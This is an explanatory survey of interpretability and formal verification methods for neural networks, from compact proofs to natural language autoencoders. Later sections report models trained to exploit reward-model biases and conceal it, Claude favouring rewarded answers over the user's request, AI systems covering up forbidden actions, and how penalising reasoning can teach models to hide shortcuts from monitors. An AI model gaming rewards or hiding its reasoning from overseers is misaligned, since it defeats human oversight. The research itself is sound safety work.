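The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The reduction in operations grows with the length of the input. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which is $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof gives a bound of 88.4% in under two minutes.

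Most of this reduction comes from the architecture, because the argument about triples works for any one-layer transformer of this kind. Using knowledge of what training produced gives only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by 25 points. The study shows that the right decomposition can greatly shorten a proof, but it gives weaker evidence that reverse-engineering the learned weights does so. Gross and colleagues also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

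One attempt to measure understanding counts the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained. This number falls from about $2^{30}$ for brute force to $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof and $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic one, so by this measure shorter proofs are associated with more understanding. That correlation is partly due to how the measure is defined, since it counts roughly what a proof has to check by enumeration.

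### What a loose bound can reveal

A proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation describes nearly all of what the network does, the remainder is small and the proven bound on accuracy stays close to the true accuracy. A loose bound is therefore a sign that the explanation is missing something.

This can be tested on the 151 networks because some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention scores with their single strongest pattern, which is a better approximation for some networks than for others. Among proofs of the same type and length, the networks with a better approximation tended to get higher bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the strength of that pattern relative to the next strongest accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

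The comparison works only between proofs of similar length. Across all 102 strategies, those that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they also compressed the network more and so lost more detail.

How the remainder is bounded also matters. One strategy approximates the direct path, which hardly affects the answer. The accuracy bound was 0.000003 with a standard bound on the approximation error and 0.633 with a better one. Both proofs rely on the same explanation, so the lower figure is weak evidence about whether the explanation is right.

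### Small errors that compound

The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. Approximating the product by its strongest pattern leaves only a small error. A shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately instead of multiplying them. But it would then have to assume that the separate errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound worthless.

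Real errors usually cancel to a large extent. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. A proof that uses the smaller figure has to show why the errors can't all have the same sign, and there may be no short reason. Gross and colleagues call such errors *structureless* and suspect that many large networks have no short, human-readable explanation of why their errors stay small.

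Even a perfect understanding of the main mechanism could shorten a worst-case proof by only a limited amount. The weights also contain many small numbers that no one has a reason to describe, and the proof has to account for all of them.

### Other small networks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the idea to a transformer with a feed-forward layer. The network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives the remainder on division by 59. Earlier work had identified what goes into the layer and what comes out, but not how its 512 neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that they approximate an integral:

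$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\big)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder, and the network combines several frequencies $k$. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, with its own value of φ, and the sum of the neurons approximates the area.

The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the curve. This limit is the same for all $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers every input. For the network the team studied most closely, the proven limit on the error was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Errors from rectangles that are too high partly cancel errors from those that are too low, but the team found no efficient way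 to prove how much. In 100 of the 151 networks they checked, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires.

Compact proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that receive two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of such networks. The new study found a symmetry that both had missed, and turned it into a proof:

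1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much the right answer wins in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, a single run settles this for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. Bound the difference between the real network's scores and the idealised ones.
4. Certify every pair for which the winning margin exceeds this difference.

On 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average bound was 50.4%, because about half the networks had bounds close to 100% and the others had bounds of 0%. Many of the networks with 0% bounds deviated from the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the required neurons. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%.

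An earlier explanation, that each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Intervention tests had not revealed a problem with it, and when the team repeated them on a network that the explanation cannot fit, the effects were in the same direction as before. The team doesn't regard the zero bound as a refutation, because the observation about the neurons is correct but incomplete, and a different way of turning it into a proof might have given a better bound. They consider a useless bound only weak evidence against an explanation, although they take a tight bound as strong evidence for one.

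In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the two rival explanations to argue that interpretability needs agreed standards for comparing theories. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes into account many of the qualities philosophers of science look for in an explanation. Jaburi also worked on the group study.

### Larger models

In these studies, people worked out the explanation and the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof automatically from a *crosscoder*. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the model's activations at layer $l$ and their reconstruction. If the layer can increase distances by a factor of at most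 $K_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where $\tau_l$ is the new error that arises because the features at one layer don't exactly predict those at the next. This shows how quickly worst-case errors can grow. If every layer doubles distances and adds an error of just 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23.

A large part of $\tau_l$ comes from features that contribute to the same neuron. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the ReLU outputs 1, but applying it to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2. The proof therefore uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total strength at a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction.

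The researchers tested the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within single feed-forward layers but useless for the whole model. As of 2026, compact proofs about the behaviour of a complete network exist only for small networks trained on artificial tasks. General verifiers can handle much larger networks, but they usually prove robustness near particular inputs rather than accuracy across all inputs.

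### Certifying that a circuit agrees with the network

A less ambitious goal is to prove that a circuit, a small part of the network, behaves like the whole. Researchers usually test this on a few inputs, with the rest of the network set to zero or to average values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to cover a continuous region of inputs instead. If $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ the circuit with everything else fixed, the requirement is

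$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

As in the stop-sign rule, the verifier handles two networks that receive the same input, here the full network and a copy of the circuit. The team used α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. Their program starts with the whole network and tries removing components one at a time. It leaves a component out only if the verifier can certify the smaller circuit.

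They compared this with an otherwise identical search that tests each removal on sampled inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST and whole filters for the other image sets:

| Images | Components, sampled search | Components, certified search | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 0.3 s and 612 s |
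| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| Runway pictures | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

Certified circuits are guaranteed to match the network on every input in the region. They needed only slightly more components than the sampled circuits, so those had mostly left out just a few parts that matter for nearby inputs. But finding the certified circuits took thousands of times longer, and the networks were small image classifiers.

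Setting the parts outside the circuit to zero can put the network into a state that no input would produce. The team therefore also certified circuits that keep working when those parts take any values they could have on inputs from a chosen region. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting the other parts to zero met this second guarantee.

The program can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose three components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the output is their XOR, which equals $x_2$ because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing both copies of $x_1$ doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a good circuit always stays good when components are added, and they give conditions on the two guarantees that ensure it does.

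The verifier plays a different role here than in compact proofs. It checks an explanation, and the check is harder than an ordinary query because it involves the network and the circuit together. A certified circuit also doesn't come with an account of what its components compute. (In the same spirit, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to bound the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders one layer at a time.)

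### Estimating an average without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggested that one way to avoid compounding errors might be to describe a network's typical behavior instead of bounding its worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their study, has pursued this idea. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a plain feed-forward network with random weights over random inputs. They do this from the weights, without running the network, and call such methods *mechanistic estimation*.

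If the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a first-layer neuron's weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a variance σ² equal to the sum of its squared weights. The average of its ReLU is then exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4σ. In later layers, the sums only approximately follow bell curves, so the method describes the activations by their *cumulants*, which are the means, the covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure the departure from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and ignores any above a chosen order.

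Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a typical error of ε, and each run of a network with $n$ neurons per layer takes about $n^2$ operations. For a fixed number of layers and small enough ε, the team proves that their best method is faster by a factor of $n$:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulants: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time, and the current program spends a lot of time on minor steps.

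The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. One test estimated how often an output neuron's value exceeds 3. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the estimates had a relative error below 30% even for events that happen about once in 570,000 runs. Sampling with that budget would almost always have found no such events and estimated their probability as zero. The team hopes that training with such estimates could make models avoid dangerous events that never occur in the training data.

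So far, the theory applies only to random weights, and it guarantees accuracy only on average over them, so the estimate for a particular network can be wrong. Training gives weights a structure that the method ignores. This may be why the method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the team used it to train a small network to imitate a random one. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think that finding the structure will probably require the training history.

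### What each method requires of a representation

The three methods differ greatly in how they treat what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network favours the right answer by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01.

A compact proof that uses no other information about these terms has to allow for a total of −1, so it can't certify the answer. For the proof to succeed, the representation has to describe the terms well enough to rule out combinations that would make the answer wrong, for every input the proof covers.

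Provable circuit discovery doesn't need a description of the terms a circuit leaves out, because the verifier includes them in its calculation. The circuit passes if the total of those terms stays within the tolerance δ throughout the region. The representation only has to divide the network into removable parts, but each new region needs its own check.

A mechanistic estimate would treat the terms as independent. If each sign were a coin toss, the terms would cancel the whole lead of 0.5 about once in 3.5 million cases. The representation can then leave out a lot, provided the omitted terms behave like noise. This is a reasonable assumption for random weights, but training can make the terms correlated, and someone who wanted to hide a rare failure in a network could make all 100 negative on one particular input.

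## Who should choose the representation?

Treating the unexplained parts of a network as noise is a choice of representation. In most of the work described so far, researchers chose the variables themselves. They could also leave the choice to experts in the field where the network will be used, to a mathematical criterion, to a separate AI system, or to the network under study. Any of these options can lead to a bad choice, and some bad choices are much easier to detect than others.

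### Experts and their concepts

Experts know which distinctions have consequences, and can question a rule that uses variables they understand, such as the distances and angles in ACAS Xu. A *concept bottleneck* gives an image classifier variables of this kind. One part of the model, $r$, turns a picture into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "red beak". The other part, $h$, computes the label from these scores and receives nothing else:

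$$f(x) = h(r(x))$$

If a score is visibly wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the label changes.

But naming a score doesn't guarantee that it measures only the named concept. The scores are usually real numbers, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 for "red beak" can carry information about something else, such as the background. Researchers call this *leakage*. The list of concepts can also omit something important. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a set of bird photographs for which experts had defined 112 visual concepts, and kept 15 of them, chosen by frequency. Choosing concepts this way can drop a rare feature even if it is the only one that separates two species.

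Zhang and colleagues tested whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more stable. Earlier studies disagreed, and they suspected that those studies had disturbed the pictures in different ways. They used an image generator that draws a picture from a latent code and has a layer of concepts in the middle. Adding noise to the code changes the picture gradually, while flipping a concept at the middle layer, for example from "present" to "absent", changes one nameable thing. A standard classifier and a concept bottleneck built on the same pretrained network then labelled the same pictures.

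On the bird dataset, random disturbances of both kinds changed the bottleneck's label more often than the standard classifier's, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference at five flipped concepts was statistically significant. On an easier dataset with ten classes, the labels from both classifiers almost never changed. In a search for the most damaging disturbances, the bottleneck withstood attacks on the latent code better than the standard classifier but was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts.

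They computed guarantees too, by *randomised smoothing*. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no change to the latent code shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.13. On the birds, the standard classifier generally had the larger guaranteed distances.

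A changed label isn't always an error in these tests, because flipping five of 15 features can turn a picture into one of a different species. The pictures were also artificial, and the team added the bottlenecks to already-trained networks, so bottlenecks trained from the start may behave differently. Still, the results are no reason to expect a network to be more reliable because people can read its variables. Adding more concepts didn't consistently help either. When the team flipped many concepts at once, the bottleneck with 27 concepts was slightly more stable than the standard classifier, and the one with 36 was slightly less stable.

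### Concepts that any good model must contain

Experts can use their concepts to read a network only if something in the network corresponds to those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that are guaranteed to have such a counterpart. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

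Two conditions define a *natural latent*:

- **Mediation:** once the value of Λ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone determines Λ, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose two cameras photograph the same traffic light, which is red or green, and each picture also includes a different car. The colours of the cars are independent of each other and of the light.

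| Possible latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | yes | yes |
| Colour of the light and of the first car | yes | no |
| Colour of the first car | no | no |
| A constant | no | yes |

Only the colour of the light is a natural latent. If Alice's latent also includes the first car, Bob may use the light alone, and then she can't determine the car's colour from his latent.

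Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice then has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy. In the exact case, once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. These two quantities are always equal by redundancy, and independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Bob's value determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob is allowed to use the whole first picture or the whole second picture as his latent, so Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

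The theorem also tolerates small errors, measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for two equally likely options. Because the flips are independent once the bias is known, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

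This criterion is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The temperature of a gas approximately satisfies both conditions, because it can be measured from any sizeable portion of the gas and distant portions are otherwise unrelated. A physicist who uses temperature can therefore expect a later theory to contain it, if that theory makes the same predictions about the portions and explains how they are related.

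However, the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. An AI system fails the first requirement for anything it predicts much better than people do. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent, even approximately. The theorem guarantees only that a translating function exists, and this function, like an unrestricted alignment map, may be too complicated for anyone to find or use. Finally, a safety rule may concern something that isn't redundant, such as the car that only the first camera recorded.

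### An AI that proposes and a program that checks

Choosing an abstraction for a verifier takes expert effort, and language models can now do some of it. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, ask a model for the abstract steps that a verifier needs, one for each operation in a neural network. The process is a loop:

1. The language model receives a description of the operation and the abstract domain, and writes several candidate steps in a small specialised programming language.
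2. A program checks the syntax and types, and another model tries to repair any mistakes.
3. A solver either proves that a candidate is sound for every possible input description or finds a counterexample.
4. If no candidate is sound, a cost function measures how far each one is from soundness. The best candidate goes back to the language model with its counterexamples.

One of Gu and colleagues' test cases is HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They report that the literature had no sound step for it in the domain they used, so the language model couldn't recall one.

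For the ReLU, the straight line between the two ends of the graph is a valid upper bound. A language model might mistakenly use the same construction for HardSigmoid on inputs from −1 to 5. That line rises from 1/3 to 1, but at $x = 3$ it is only about 0.78, below the function's value of 1. The solver would reject the step and could return $x = 3$ as a counterexample.

Gu and colleagues report that the loop matches handwritten steps for common operations and finds precise ones for operations that had none. The proposer doesn't have to be competent or even honest, as with Claude's proofs about software, because the solver's proof doesn't depend on where the candidate came from. A bad proposer can only waste time or produce bounds that are sound but too loose to be useful. Users still have to trust the solver and the mathematical description of the operation.

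The same division of labour can cover the abstraction of a whole network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, which Elboher, Isac and colleagues published in June 2025, splits a proof into one part that establishes the claim for the simplified network and another that shows the simplification is sound. For example, suppose the claim is that the output of $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the network from the discussion of merging, stays below 1,500 for $x$ between 20 and 21. The merged network is $7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$. The first part of the proof shows that the merged output is at most 1,470. The second shows that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$, so the merged output is never lower than the original. A separate checker can confirm both parts without knowing why anyone chose to merge these neurons.

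The solver can check soundness because it has both of the mathematical objects that soundness relates, but it can't check whether a detector captures the meaning of a concept. If a language model proposes a detector for stop signs, the solver has no formula for stop signs to compare it with, so the proposer's motives and mistakes matter. Someone who wants a driving network to pass can propose a detector that misses the difficult signs, and the proof of the braking rule will still be valid. A person can approve detections one photograph at a time, as in the method that turns English rules into queries, but can't check every possible picture.

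### Asking the model itself

The network under study already has some way of representing whatever it uses, so one could try to get the description from the network. *Natural language autoencoders* do this in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector $h$ from the original model in place of a token and writes a text $z$ of a few paragraphs. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the early layers of its copy, receives the text and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average of

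$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error.

This loss doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. In principle, the verbaliser could write "cat" for every text about dogs, and the reconstructor could learn to translate it back. To avoid nonsense, the team first trained both copies on text of roughly the right kind. They produced this text by giving another model, Claude Opus 4.5, hundreds of thousands of snippets and asking what a language model reading them would be thinking about. After this initial training, the autoencoder explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

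The autoencoder's explanations can suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, so the team looked for training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer, and found them.

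Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit with a known solution. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover what the odd behaviours had in common. Agents that couldn't search the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the common cause.

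A success rate of 12–15% is low, but earlier tools had depended on access to the training data for this task. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well with search alone, and adding the autoencoder did not improve their results. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer included particular biases but not the idea of reward-model bias.

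Another use is to look for suspicions that a model doesn't express. In a safety test where Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, one explanation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude's written reasoning mentioned no such suspicion. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion in 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These rates are best for comparisons, because the team examined 50 tokens per conversation and counted a conversation if any token showed suspicion. A false alarm on one token in 1,000 would therefore flag about 5% of conversations. When the team rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the measured suspicion stayed the same or fell, as expected if the method measures something real.

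### Fluent and often false

Many statements in these explanations are false. For example, when the input was about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's autoencoder on Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for recurring themes, and trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

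These percentages concern the input text, which anyone can look up, but an auditor wants to know about the model's internal reasoning, and there is nowhere to look that up.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests how much the result depends on the warm start. Its authors trained autoencoders on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed only what Claude wrote at the beginning. In one version, every explanation ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 12% of training, presumably because it used up space without helping reconstruction. In another version, they told Claude to make every statement false:

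| | Warm start on Claude's best guesses | Warm start on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one produced hardly any true statements. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true, as it was for sparse autoencoder features. Part of the reason may be that Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 67% of the variance.

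The experiment used a small model and little data, and even its ordinary autoencoder was much less truthful than Anthropic's. In Anthropic's runs, the share of false claims stayed about the same during training instead of rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a hidden code, because paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This test can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not an autoencoder that consistently writes "cat" for "dog", because the translation would contain the same error.

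The results also make it unclear who is choosing the representation. The model's own copies write the explanations, but the vocabulary and much of the truthfulness come from another model's guesses. The method is probably best used as an untrusted source of hypotheses. The suspicion about Russian was useful because the team could confirm it by searching the training data. The team also confirmed some readings by intervention. In a toy experiment, the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and added the resulting change in activations to the model, which made it give odd numbers more often. Such tests support particular explanations, but unlike a solver's proof, they don't cover every case.

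### When training uses the check

So far the network has been fixed, but a developer may also train it to do well on a check. That training can change the network's behaviour or how the behaviour appears in the representation the check uses.

For example, a developer might try to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalising every shortcut that its written reasoning mentions. The model could respond by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Someone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would see the same apparent improvement in both cases.

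If training penalises the model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might keep using them but stop mentioning them. Suppose using a shortcut earns 1 point, mentioning it in the reasoning loses 2, and not using it earns 0. Using the shortcut and mentioning it then scores −1, while using it without mentioning it scores 1. Training therefore favours using the shortcut without mentioning it, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

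The same pressure would apply to other representations. If developers trained a model until its autoencoder's explanations looked harmless, the model's thoughts could become harmless, or the verbaliser could describe harmful thoughts as harmless. In a concept bottleneck, training for accurate species labels can reward leakage, because extra information hidden in the "red beak" score may help identify the species.

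Harapanahalli and Coogan trained controllers against a sound verifier, penalising them when it could not prove that the vehicle would stay in a safe region. A controller can pass this check only if the property is true of the mathematical model. It therefore cannot learn to pass while lacking the property, whereas a language model can learn to leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning. Training can still produce a controller that passes but behaves badly if the specification differs from what people meant, or if the mathematical model differs from the real vehicle. So developers can safely optimise against a representation to the extent that someone has proved the link between it and the behaviour they care about. Nobody has proved such a link for written reasoning or learned concepts.

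### Descriptions for the problems at hand

A complete account of a network's mechanisms would make this dilemma less serious, because a hidden shortcut would appear somewhere in it. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards such an account by trying to break models down into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team's priorities changed substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

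Developers need ways to monitor activations directly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it.

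Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Under this approach, the problem largely determines the representation. To find out whether a model believed that the system it attacked was part of a test, investigators need a variable for that belief and some evidence that the belief affected the model's actions. They don't need to know what every neuron does. This is reasonable because compact proofs so far cover only tiny networks in full, and dictionaries of features vary between training runs.

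A description built from a handful of useful variables supports fewer conclusions than a complete decomposition would. It can help to explain an incident that someone has noticed or to monitor for a kind of misconduct that someone has thought of. But it can't support the claim that a model contains no mechanism for some dangerous behaviour, as a complete decomposition might have, because the mechanism may lie in the part of the network that the variables leave out.
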